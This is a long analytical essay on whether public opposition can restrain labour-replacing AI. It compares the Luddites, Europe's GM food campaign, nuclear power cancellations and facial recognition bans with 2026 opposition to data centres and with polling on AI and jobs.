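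Polanyi thought that protective reactions between the world wars had strained the economy and helped fascism win power, but he also made a good case for delaying change. He argued that Tudor and early Stuart governments failed to stop landowners from enclosing common land, but gave people time to find other ways to live by slowing enclosure down. By that standard the Swing rioters partly succeeded, since labourers in some villages kept their winter work for years longer than they otherwise would have.

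### Did workers' power end the pause?

Allen explains the end of the pause in wage growth without referring to pushback. In his model, new technology raises the demand for capital, so profits rise, and owners save and invest much of them. Eventually they build enough mills and machines to meet that demand, and wages start to grow along with output. On this account, wages would have recovered even if Parliament had rejected every factory law.

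The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson disagree in *Power and Progress* (2023), arguing that higher productivity raises wages only if the technology makes employers want more workers and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Early textile machines mostly replaced skilled adults, often with children. Later industries such as the railways created many new kinds of job, while decades of campaigning, strikes and reform gave workers more influence over pay and law.

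Allen's figures fit each explanation in a different period. Real wages grew by 0.86% a year from 1830 to 1860, before most working men could vote and while unions were still legally weak, so organised power can hardly have been the main reason wages started to grow. From 1860 to 1900 they grew by 1.61% a year, faster than output per worker at 1.03%. Workers gained votes and stronger unions in those years, which fits Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation, though cheap imported grain also helped by lowering the price of food. I think economic growth ended the stagnation and workers' power then helped decide how much of the growth they got.

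### What carries over to AI

Some of this history applies to AI with little change. Voluntary agreements break down when one firm can profit by ignoring them. Firms can most easily introduce new technology while jobs are plentiful and few people feel threatened. People who lose their work early may get nothing from a reform that arrives a generation later. Skill is not much of a defence either. Jedlička expects today's threatened professionals to organise better than the machine-breakers did, but the croppers lost despite being highly skilled and well organised.

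The public's largest advantage over the Luddites is political. Most Luddites could not vote for the Parliament they had to persuade, whereas nearly every adult in a democracy can now vote. Frey warns that workers who lose out could use their votes to block new technology. Modern states also support people who lose their jobs. Voth told the American Economic Association that this support matters more as technology destroys more jobs, because it lets society accept the machines without leaving some people far worse off. The Swing rioters had poor relief, but it was already under strain.

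Other differences make resistance to AI harder. Villagers knew which barn held the threshing machine, and later campaigners against nuclear power or modified crops could protest at a plant or a field. The AI that answers a phone company's calls can run in another country, and wrecking one computer would not stop it. AI may also spread much faster than earlier machines did. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770, which means it would take more than 170 years to double. He warns against using the Industrial Revolution as an example of rapid labour-saving progress. If Parliament fell decades behind a slow change, a faster one would need a much quicker response.

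The availability of new jobs may be the most important difference. Caprettini and Voth divided their parishes by distance from the nearest manufacturing town and found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half. They treat this as suggestive, but the likely reason is that a labourer who lost his threshing work could walk to a town and find another job. Threshing machines created few good jobs, since horses, women and boys could run them. The new work came from other industries, which still needed large numbers of people.

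Those jobs also gave workers the power that Acemoglu and Johnson describe. Mill owners and railway companies could not operate without their staff, so strikes were expensive and employers had reason to negotiate with unions. If AI replaces call-centre agents but other employers still need people, the agents may move into other work as the farm labourers did, with all the hardship that involved. If AI can also do most of the new work, they will have no similar jobs to move to, and a strike will cost employers much less.

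## When has the public stopped a new technology?

Unlike the machine-breakers, shoppers and voters have sometimes stopped a new technology. Several countries turned away from building nuclear reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and in the late 1990s British supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand food in under two years. These are the strongest precedents for the optimistic view. The bans on facial recognition that US cities passed from 2019 are a smaller precedent, but they are closer to the case of corporate automation because facial recognition is software.

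### How supermarkets dropped modified food

In the 1990s, genetically modified (GM) food in Europe was mainly North American soya and maize used in processed foods. These crops carried added genes that let them survive weedkiller or resist insects. According to an article posted by IATP, a US farm policy group, European shoppers distrusted them because of recent food scares, such as "mad cow" disease and dioxin in animal feed, though nobody had proved that GM food harmed health. American shoppers ate similar ingredients and hardly objected.

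In March 1998, the British frozen food retailer Iceland became the first chain to promise that its own products would contain no GM ingredients, as Prospect's *The gene cuisine* reported. Sainsbury's followed a year later and formed a consortium with Marks & Spencer, Carrefour, Migros and other chains to find unmodified supplies, according to Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999). Tesco, Britain's largest chain, held out until the end of April 1999. The Independent reported that Tesco and Unilever, the world's largest food manufacturer, gave way hours after a government minister had defended GM crops. By December, few if any own-label products contained GM ingredients, according to Houchin (1999) in *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce*.

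Tesco's reasons show why this campaign was easier to win than most boycotts. Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* (1999) reports that one in four shoppers in a Tesco survey wanted GM products removed, and that customers saw "no new benefits" in them. The other shoppers would not miss the ingredients, so Tesco could satisfy a minority without annoying anyone else. It had little to change, since only a little over 150 of its 20,000 own-label products contained GM soya or maize. Losing one customer in a hundred to Sainsbury's, however, would have cut its annual sales of £18.5 billion by about £185 million.

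Competition therefore helped the campaigners, because each chain that dropped GM ingredients made it riskier for the others to keep them. Competition works against opponents of automation, since a firm that automates pushes its rivals to automate too. Enough shoppers complained about GM food to jam the supermarkets' phone lines, but shoppers did not have to read labels or organise.

Governments reinforced the supermarkets' decision. After October 1998 the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crop or food for more than five years. This freeze was informal. Approvals needed broad support from member states, and in June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, said they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The freeze ended in May 2004, once those rules were in force, but shops had little interest in selling food with a GM label. GMWatch's *UK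 supermarkets to stay GM-free* (2004) reported that no British supermarket used GM ingredients in its own-label food.

The victory was less complete where shoppers could not tell that GM crops had been used. Greenpeace also pressed supermarkets over animal feed, and in *UK supermarkets move out of GM-fed animal products* it credited "direct consumer pressure" with early progress. But Europe kept importing large amounts of GM soya for feed, and EU rules do not require labels on meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat it.

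In June 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for gene editing in plants, which is more precise than older genetic modification and often adds no genes from another species. Plants whose changes could have come from conventional breeding get a simplified procedure, while more heavily altered plants stay under the GM rules (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). The simplified procedure excludes plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce their own insecticide, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, and the law applies only from 2028. Organic farmers may not use gene-edited plants, and countries may ban cultivation of the more heavily altered ones, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

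Twenty-seven years after Tesco's decision, the kinds of crop that started the dispute still face the strict rules. Europe Sun's list of edited crops includes low-gluten wheat, which offers some shoppers a benefit that weedkiller-resistant soya did not.

### Did protest or cost end nuclear building?

The number of working reactors worldwide rose quickly until the mid-1980s and then levelled off. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, date the change to the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Before the disaster, the average democracy with nuclear power added about one reactor a year. Immediately afterwards, that fell to fewer than one every two years, and eventually to none. They estimate that growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year in each democracy and by no more than 0.3 elsewhere. This suggests that governments stopped building reactors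 where voters could punish them for it.

The timing is a problem for this explanation because reactors take years to build. AEI's *Can America build nuclear again* finds that US plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months, but that by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. Many of the reactors due to open just after Chernobyl would therefore have been under construction since the 1970s. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) reports that US utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by 1979. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) finds that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Chernobyl may have prevented a recovery, but the US decline had begun before it.

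Cost was a large part of the reason. AEI puts US construction costs at about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. But protest and cost are hard to separate, because opponents could make a plant more expensive without blocking it. The Diablo Canyon plant in California drew record crowds of protesters, state agencies gave its opponents many chances to intervene, and it opened about ten years late. Interest accumulates throughout such a delay, while the plant produces no electricity to sell. In a hypothetical case, a $3 billion debt at 8% interest would grow to about $6.5 billion after ten years.

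Utilities also needed regulators' permission to raise their prices. *The impact of social activism on corporate nonmarket performance* studied regulators' decisions on these requests between 1970 and 1995 and found that utilities facing anti-nuclear protests got less favorable rulings.

Benson looked for the same effect in construction costs. In US states with more environmentalist politics, nuclear plants cost more to build but coal plants did not, so high local wages or land prices are unlikely to explain the difference. Benson calls this evidence suggestive because the data don't directly measure local opposition. According to the paper, residents avoid the problem that defeats many boycotts because they already have a local government that can act for all of them, and its politicians want their votes.

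Engineers' accounts allow a larger role for other causes. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that 72% of the rise in US costs from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering services and site supervision. For the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in, they attributed about 30% of the rise in cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspections and checks that interfered with the work. Roughly 40% came from worsening performance on site, such as crews waiting for tools and materials, and the rest from redesign, some of it also for safety. The building accounts for only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, so these shares may not hold for the whole plant.

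ExchangeMonitor's *Growing cost of U.S. nuclear construction is triggered by policy decisions* (2026) reports the view of Roger Pielke of the American Enterprise Institute that regulatory changes during construction were the largest single cause of rising costs. Even if he is right, regulators were responding to accidents and engineering problems as well as to protesters. Costs can also rise sharply without mass protest. The two newest US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, faced far less opposition than reactors did in the 1970s, but Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that they came in more than $16 billion over estimate and seven years late.

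*Useless Protest?* (Giugni, 2007) compared US protests with later policy changes between 1977 and 1995. It found that movements had little or no effect by themselves, and needed political allies and favourable public opinion at the same time. A study of national trends could easily miss a ten-year delay at one plant, but the result is a reason not to give protesters all the credit.

Makarin and colleagues identify some of the allies of nuclear power's opponents. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, and British MPs sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against it. Opponents of labour-replacing AI will find it harder to recruit a rich industry as an ally, since most large companies hope to use AI themselves.

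Voters' clearest victories were the closures of nuclear plants that were already running, because high construction costs can't explain closing a finished plant. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its last two plants in 1990. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster, 94% of Italian voters rejected new reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament*. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and Taiwan in 2025.

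Two of these decisions are now being reversed. In September 2026 the Italian Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that prepares a return to nuclear power, though construction is still years away, according to nuclear-news' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). In November, Taiwan's voters chose to scrap the policy that had closed their plants. One of those plants could restart in two years, according to nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy* (2026). Italy will probably have gone more than 40 years without nuclear power before a new reactor opens. A ban on reactors creates a kind of lock-in too, because a country that has lost its sites, suppliers and trained engineers can't quickly return to nuclear power.

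### Facial recognition, a test on software

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). Within three years, at least 16 more municipalities had followed, according to the digital rights group EFF. The total eventually reached 21 cities and the state of Vermont, according to a trade association quoted in an article shared on NewsBlur. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so most never faced a ban.

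Most of the facial recognition bans covered only government. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using the technology (Kohne and Kocsis, 2020, *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*). San Francisco gave up very little by passing its ban, because its police were not using facial recognition at the time, according to MIT Technology Review.

The bans were also easy to get round. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) found that police in Boston might still have access to the technology through other agencies, and that police in Northampton, Massachusetts, could also use results from businesses. A ban on software is easier to evade than a ban on reactors because someone outside the city can run the software and share the results. A phone company could similarly evade a ban on AI by sending its calls to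 a system abroad.

Several bans on facial recognition did not last. Virginia and New Orleans let their police use it again in 2022, within two years of restricting it. When Anchorage, Alaska, passed a near-total ban on government use in 2023, Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum* noted that other legislatures had recently "neutered" theirs. San Francisco's voters expanded police surveillance powers in March 2024. According to *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), an article critical of the change on the local news site 48 Hills, the city's ban is no longer effective. Police could start using the software again at once because it required no construction.

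Some companies voluntarily restricted sales of facial recognition. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon paused police use of its tool for a year, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it. Police sales were a tiny part of these companies' business, and police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI. These decisions show that public anger can make large firms give up a small market, but giving up the savings from automation would be a much bigger sacrifice.

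### What made a public veto possible

Five conditions explain much of why some victories lasted and others were fragile. In the table, a "choke point" is a step that a technology cannot avoid and that a few decision-makers control.

| Condition | Modified food and nuclear power | Labour-replacing AI |
|---|---|---|
| A close substitute | Ordinary soya; electricity from coal or gas | Human workers, usually at a higher price and only while some firm still employs them |
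| A few choke points | Supermarket chains; EU approvals; reactor permits | Few for software, more for data centres and for licensed work such as medicine |
| A harm people fear for themselves | Illness; radiation | Strong for workers who expect to lose their jobs, weak for most customers |
| A benefit buyers cannot see | Savings for farmers; electricity that is the same whatever its source | Often visible, as lower prices or faster service |
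| Little loss from rivals abroad | Imported food has to meet the same rules; most electricity is made near its users | Large, since foreign rivals can automate and sell more cheaply |

Labour-replacing AI meets the last two conditions least well. Tesco's customers lost nothing by avoiding GM soya, but the phone company's customers would lose their discount and instant answers. Tesco's rivals sold to the same shoppers, whereas a manufacturer that keeps its workers has to compete with automated factories abroad. A government could tax or ban imports from automated firms, but inspectors could not identify them by testing the goods, as they can with GM soya, because a shirt carries no trace of whether a person or software did the manufacturer's accounts.

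Consumer pushback works best when people are afraid. Someone who expects to lose a job has more at stake than a shopper worried about genetically modified soya oil. But workers do not all expect to lose their jobs in the same year, while a worry about food can affect nearly everyone at once.

The conditions hold best in services that people receive in person, such as nursing and teaching. A hospital cannot move its patients abroad, licensing boards already serve as choke points, and parents who worry about AI teachers are worried about their own children. Music has a choke point too. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, much as the supermarkets kept GM food off their shelves. Blocking AI at these points would change how some industries automate, but it would leave most office work exposed to automation.

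### Did these cases succeed only because someone chose the winners?

A fair test of the conditions behind the public's victories includes cases where those conditions held but the public lost or never tried to win. American shoppers had the same substitutes as Europeans, saw just as little benefit in GM crops, and also bought from large chains. But they were less afraid, and GM ingredients stayed in their food. The other conditions were evidently not enough without fear.

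Nuclear reactors raised the same fears of radiation in France as in the United States, but France's centralised state gave opponents fewer places to intervene. AEI finds that French construction costs rose much less than American ones, and France kept building through the 1980s. This fits the idea that choke points matter, though France also built many reactors to standard designs, which would have kept costs down anyway.

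A handful of cases can't show how much each condition matters. They also make success look more common than it is, because historians write more about technologies the public stopped than about those people complained about and then used. The American musicians had a close substitute and over a million signatures, but audiences could hear the benefit of sound films.

### The cost of stopping the wrong thing

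A public veto can also do harm. When democracies stopped building reactors, they burned more coal and gas. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the resulting air pollution took 318 million years of life worldwide after 1986. They warn against taking the figure literally, and they could not estimate how many people might have died in accidents at the reactors that were never built. Much of the estimate also depends on attributing the slowdown to Chernobyl, which is doubtful because reactors were already being cancelled before the accident. It is still plausible that the slowdown increased deaths from pollution, and they cite a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that found similar harm in Germany. Fossil fuels partly replaced the reactors that Germany closed after Fukushima, at a cost to society of three to eight billion euros a year.

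Blocking new nuclear reactors did not remove the danger people feared. Democracies that built few new reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues find that these plants were more likely to have accidents.

Automation raises the same problem because one technology can do both good and harm. An AI system that replaces a hospital's booking clerks might also shorten the wait for a scan. A ban would protect the clerks but deny patients the shorter wait, while a tax or a generous payment to the clerks could help both groups. Such measures are harder to explain in a slogan than a ban, and a supermarket cannot introduce them by changing what it stocks.

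## Has opposition to data centres slowed AI?

A large data centre needs land, a lot of electricity, permits from local and state officials, and often water for cooling. In many US towns, a small council can refuse the zoning change that a project depends on. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes data centres as a proxy for wider worries about AI. People have little influence over how tech firms release AI, but they can easily organise against a building that needs local approval.

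A vote against a data centre also avoids the main weakness of a boycott because it binds everyone in the town, so residents don't have to worry that their neighbours are cheating. Most voters give up little beyond some tax revenue for the town, since they can still use chatbots.

Investors have started to take opposition to data centres seriously. According to Fortune (2026), Morgan Stanley wrote in August 2026 that "capital alone no longer clears a site" and that developers should treat political backlash as a cost, like land or power.

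### What the votes of 3 November did

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results went against development (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. The results slightly overstate public opposition, because opponents put many of the measures on the ballot themselves, in places where they were already organised. Still, 76% of voters in an NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community (Stanciuc, *US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures*, 2026).

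More than half of the measures, 21 in all, were in Ohio. Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned data centres outright. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the demand of 25,000 homes. That limit still excludes most modern data centres. Stargate Frontier, a Texas site under construction, is due to use 1,820 megawatts.

Some of the Ohio measures set zoning rules or challenged a particular rezoning, while others amended a city's charter, as Ruddock explains in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). A charter is a city's basic law, and a council cannot repeal an amendment to it without going back to the voters. This matters because councils are often keener on data centres than residents are. Trenton's council refused to put a ban to the vote even though five residents had collected more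 than twice the signatures they needed, and the state's Supreme Court ordered it to hold the vote, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. The ban then passed easily.

A city's ban applies only within the city, however, so a developer can try the next township. Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the local bans, wants to add the 25-megawatt limit to the state constitution, but it missed the 2026 ballot and now hopes for 2027, according to Henry in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*.

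The seven votes in Illinois were weaker. Several were advisory questions about data centres or a moratorium. An advisory result does not bind a council, although voters may later punish councillors who ignore it. In Piqua, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta project.

### The races in Ohio and Texas

Data centres also featured in races for higher office. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on advertisements that called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, and won Husted's seat. In the exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centres as "crucial or major" in their choice of candidate for Congress. That does not prove that the issue decided any race. Ruddock points out that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also angry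 about other things, including the price of groceries and petrol.

The Texas governor's race shows how quickly a politician can change position and then change back. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, signed a 20-year tax break for large data centres in 2015 and was still calling Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium. As rural communities turned against the projects, Abbott called for an end to the tax break, paused new grid connections, and on 21 September told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres.

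Even then, some permits got through. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. Many applications had passed through an automated filing system. The regulator then suspended 17 construction approvals and switched to paper forms.

Hinojosa had predicted that Abbott would lift the pause straight after the election. Abbott lost, and within two weeks the regulator was issuing permits again, as Mesa recounts in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026). One of the first permits went to a gas-fired power plant for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. The pause had lasted about eight weeks.

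Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and can order a new pause at once, but laws the legislature passes in the spring would not generally take effect until September. Her moratorium would cover "any new permits", so developers that already hold permits could carry on. She has told CNN that she does not hate data centres, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas". Developers could still build under the laws she wants, which would require union labour, end subsidies and secrecy agreements, give communities a say over sites, and make developers show that households will not pay more for power or water.

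### Pauses and proposals

Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, wrote after the election that the AI buildout "was on the ballot this year, and it lost", but added that earlier efforts to slow it had been temporary or had "struggled to advance" (Cameron, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, 2026).

The record up to November supports this. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, according to *Q1 2026*, a report by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. Maine came closest, but supporters of its bill to block new data centres above 20 megawatts until late 2027 fell one House vote short. New York imposed a statewide moratorium by executive order in July, but it pauses state environmental permits for at most a year, and only for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more.

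Aliaga's judgement may be out of date since the election. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses too, and Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. A developer would find it much harder to avoid bans on that scale than a ban in Granville. But "likely to restrict" covers anything from new rules on water to a complete stop, and more than half of the planned capacity is in other states.

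### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Local opposition blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to a CNBC figure that Axios cites. Some of the delayed projects may still be built. The research service Heatmap Pro, which counts only cancellations, found at least 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023, according to Gizmodo (2026). The two counts use different methods, but they suggest that about half of the contested projects were cancelled.

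Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports the same proportion for the first nine months of 2026, when the sums were much larger. Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and the climate company Relae's figures come from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Value |
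|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September | Heatmap News | Cancelled | – | $130 billion |
| July–September | Relae, in McLaren | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Adding these rows together could count some projects twice, since one stuck for six months could appear in two of them. Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and Heatmap thinks its own is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned spending. Both groups agree, though, that cancellations are rising quickly. Relae counted seven in the same quarter of 2025.

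Of Relae's 16 cancellations, seven were formal refusals by local governments, four resulted from zoning bans, and five were withdrawals by developers. Most were therefore official decisions, as one would expect at a choke point.

These totals don't show how many projects moved to another town or resumed later. This gap is serious because a developer that leaves one county and builds in the next loses time and money but no computing power. Some refusals may not last. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers have begun to fight back and have won some of their cases. Some cancelled projects might have failed anyway for lack of power, equipment or a paying customer.

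The counts also miss some of the opposition's effect. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that governments from Alaska to Florida now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one. If local opposition deters a developer from applying, no cancellation is recorded.

### Is AI's computing power growing more slowly?

There is no sign yet that opposition has slowed AI. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts planned investment at about $3 trillion, in 3,146 US projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. By Heatmap's count of $260 billion, opponents have removed about 9% of that pipeline. Industrial Info Resources also ran the headline *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* in October.

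The companies are committing money as if they expect to find enough sites. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). This total includes equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it is not directly comparable with the construction pipeline.

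Computing power is a better measure than money. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, October 2026). Growth was faster in 2023, but it slowed before cancellations became common. Epoch also finds that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, rose even faster, largely because of newer chips (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, November 2026).

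Both estimates end in mid-2026, and about half of the year's cancellations by value came after that. A large data centre also takes a year or more to build, so most of the projects that opponents stopped in 2026 would not have been running yet. Any effect on computing power would appear in 2027 or 2028.

How large could it be? Suppose opponents permanently prevent a fraction f of all new computing power, and the rest keeps doubling every nine months. AI companies then reach any given level later than they otherwise would, by

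delay = 9 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months.

The delay is a little over a month if opponents block 9%, about five months if they block a third, and nine months if they block half. These estimates overstate the opponents' effect, because Epoch's figures cover the whole world and the cancellations are in the United States.

Opponents would slow AI far more by reducing the growth rate of computing power. If that rate fell from 2.5-fold a year to 1.5-fold, computing power would take almost seven years to grow as much as it now does in three. To do that, they would have to block a larger share of new projects every year. Heatmap's figures are at least moving in that direction. It estimates that about $1 trillion of investment faces sustained or meaningful opposition. If half of that failed, about a sixth of the planned $3 trillion would be lost.

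But blocking a site reduces AI companies' total computing power only if approved sites, and the electricity to run them, are scarcer than chips. In May 2026, the credit rating agency Moody's considered chip shortages a more acute problem than local opposition, according to Fortune (2026). While chips are the bottleneck, blocking a site in Ohio mostly means that the same chips are installed somewhere else.

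### What people object to

Most of the complaints are about living near a data centre or paying for its electricity. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Brookings cites, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise their electricity rates, and only 14% were willing to live close to one. As recently as September 2025, a Heatmap poll found 44% in favour of building data centres and 42% against.

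*Why AI data centers are being blocked*, by Carbon Direct (now Relae), looked at 46 projects that opponents had blocked or stalled since 2024. Residents complained about water, electricity rates, air pollution from gas generators and the loss of farmland. In the seven cases the company studied in depth, the most consistent cause of opposition was secrecy, such as officials signing non-disclosure agreements or a shell company hiding the eventual user. Carbon Direct sells developers advice on handling communities, so it has some interest in finding that better handling would help.

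When critics of data centres mention jobs, they often mean that a data centre employs few people once it is built, not that AI will replace workers. A town could drop that complaint if the developer offered 500 permanent jobs, even if the computers inside went on to replace 50,000 workers elsewhere. Brookings thinks fear of AI taking jobs lies behind some of the anger, and it is probably right, but neither the ballot measures nor the polls distinguish that fear from concern about electricity bills.

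This mixture of motives helps win votes, because a farmer worried about the water table and a programmer worried about being replaced can sign the same petition. Republican-leaning counties hosted 28 of the 46 projects in Carbon Direct's study, and a campaign against automation itself might have struggled to unite such a wide range of people.

It also makes the opposition easier to buy off. Seven large AI and tech companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their projects need. If they keep it, and electricity bills stop rising, they will have answered the most common objection without saving any call-centre jobs. According to Carbon Direct, such offers tend to fail once a community is angry. The pledge may therefore help the next round of projects more than the current one. In the terms used for the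 phone company, this would be reshaping, because the data centres would still be built but the companies would pay for the power infrastructure.

### Would scarcer computing power save jobs?

If opponents did make computing power scarce, AI would cost more, and some firms would keep workers they would otherwise have replaced. The effect depends on how much cheaper AI was to begin with. Suppose the phone company's $60 million saving already accounts for the $20 million a year it pays its AI supplier. The supplier could double its price and the company would still save $40 million. The price would have to quadruple before the AI cost as much as the 2,000 agents.

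Higher computing costs would reduce automation more in tasks where the saving is small. In the five-firm example of Falk and Tsoukalas's model, AI cost 0.3 of a worker's wage per task and firms automated 63% of their tasks. If scarcity doubled that cost to 0.6, they would automate 33%, slightly less than under the automation tax. So expensive computing could in principle limit automation much as the tax would. But the extra money would go to existing data-centre owners, while a tax would give the government money to spend on displaced workers.

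Scarce computing power would also go to the highest bidders. A firm that can replace a $40,000 salary will outbid a student who wants help with an essay, so free chatbots would probably become slower or worse well before the phone company lost access to AI. Opposition to data centres could then take away some of what people like about AI while much of the replacement of workers continued.

Better models and chips would erode the scarcity of computing power over time. If its price doubles but engineers halve the amount needed to handle a phone call, the computing for each call costs the same as before. A company can also put newer chips into an existing building, often without needing the council's permission. Ohio's 25-megawatt limit applies to electricity, and the amount of work an AI system can do with 25 megawatts keeps rising.

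Companies could also move their data centres abroad. A signal can cross the Atlantic and return in under a tenth of a second, so a caller would hardly notice if the phone company's AI ran in another country. Training a new model can happen almost anywhere, because no customer is waiting for a reply. A foreign site would still need chips, power and permits, and it may face local opposition too. Some governments and hospitals will not send their data abroad. These obstacles would slow a move, but they seem unlikely to prevent one if half of the United States blocked data centres.

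A shortage of computing power might matter more for developing new systems. If AI companies had less of it for training and experiments, models that could replace a manager or an engineer might arrive later. That would help people whose jobs AI cannot yet do, but it would do little for the agents at the phone company, whom AI can already replace.

Opposition to data centres does not yet explain anything about the job market. Employers cited AI in 121,401 US job cuts announced from January to October 2026, but only 1,265 of those came in October, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Cameron reports. The protests do not explain the low October figure, because the data centres that were running in September were still running in October.

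Cameron also describes an analysis by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which "public skepticism" and "regulatory friction" do keep the effects on employment manageable. In their scenario, the friction limits how widely firms adopt AI. A town can't limit adoption by refusing a building permit, because the phone company can close its call centre without a zoning change or a vote in Piqua.

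## Do fears about jobs become rules that restrain automation?

A law or a union contract can govern decisions that building permits don't cover, such as whether a phone company may replace its customer service agents with AI. Polls suggest that the public would welcome such rules. But before public opinion restrains firms, voters have to blame AI or the firms that use it, a party has to take up the cause, and a government has to pass a law strict enough to change what firms do.

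### What people tell pollsters

The polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

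More people also expect job losses. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the biggest increase among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Someone who expects other people to lose their jobs may well support a law to protect them, but is less likely to strike or change parties over the issue than someone who fears for their own job.

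Question wording does not explain the public's generally negative view of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five good surveys that asked different questions, and in every one more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. A bigger weakness is that the AP-NORC poll did not make people choose between goals. About half of adults also gave high priority to promoting innovation, and respondents could ask for both without giving anything up, whereas a legislator voting on an automation tax has to trade one off against the other.

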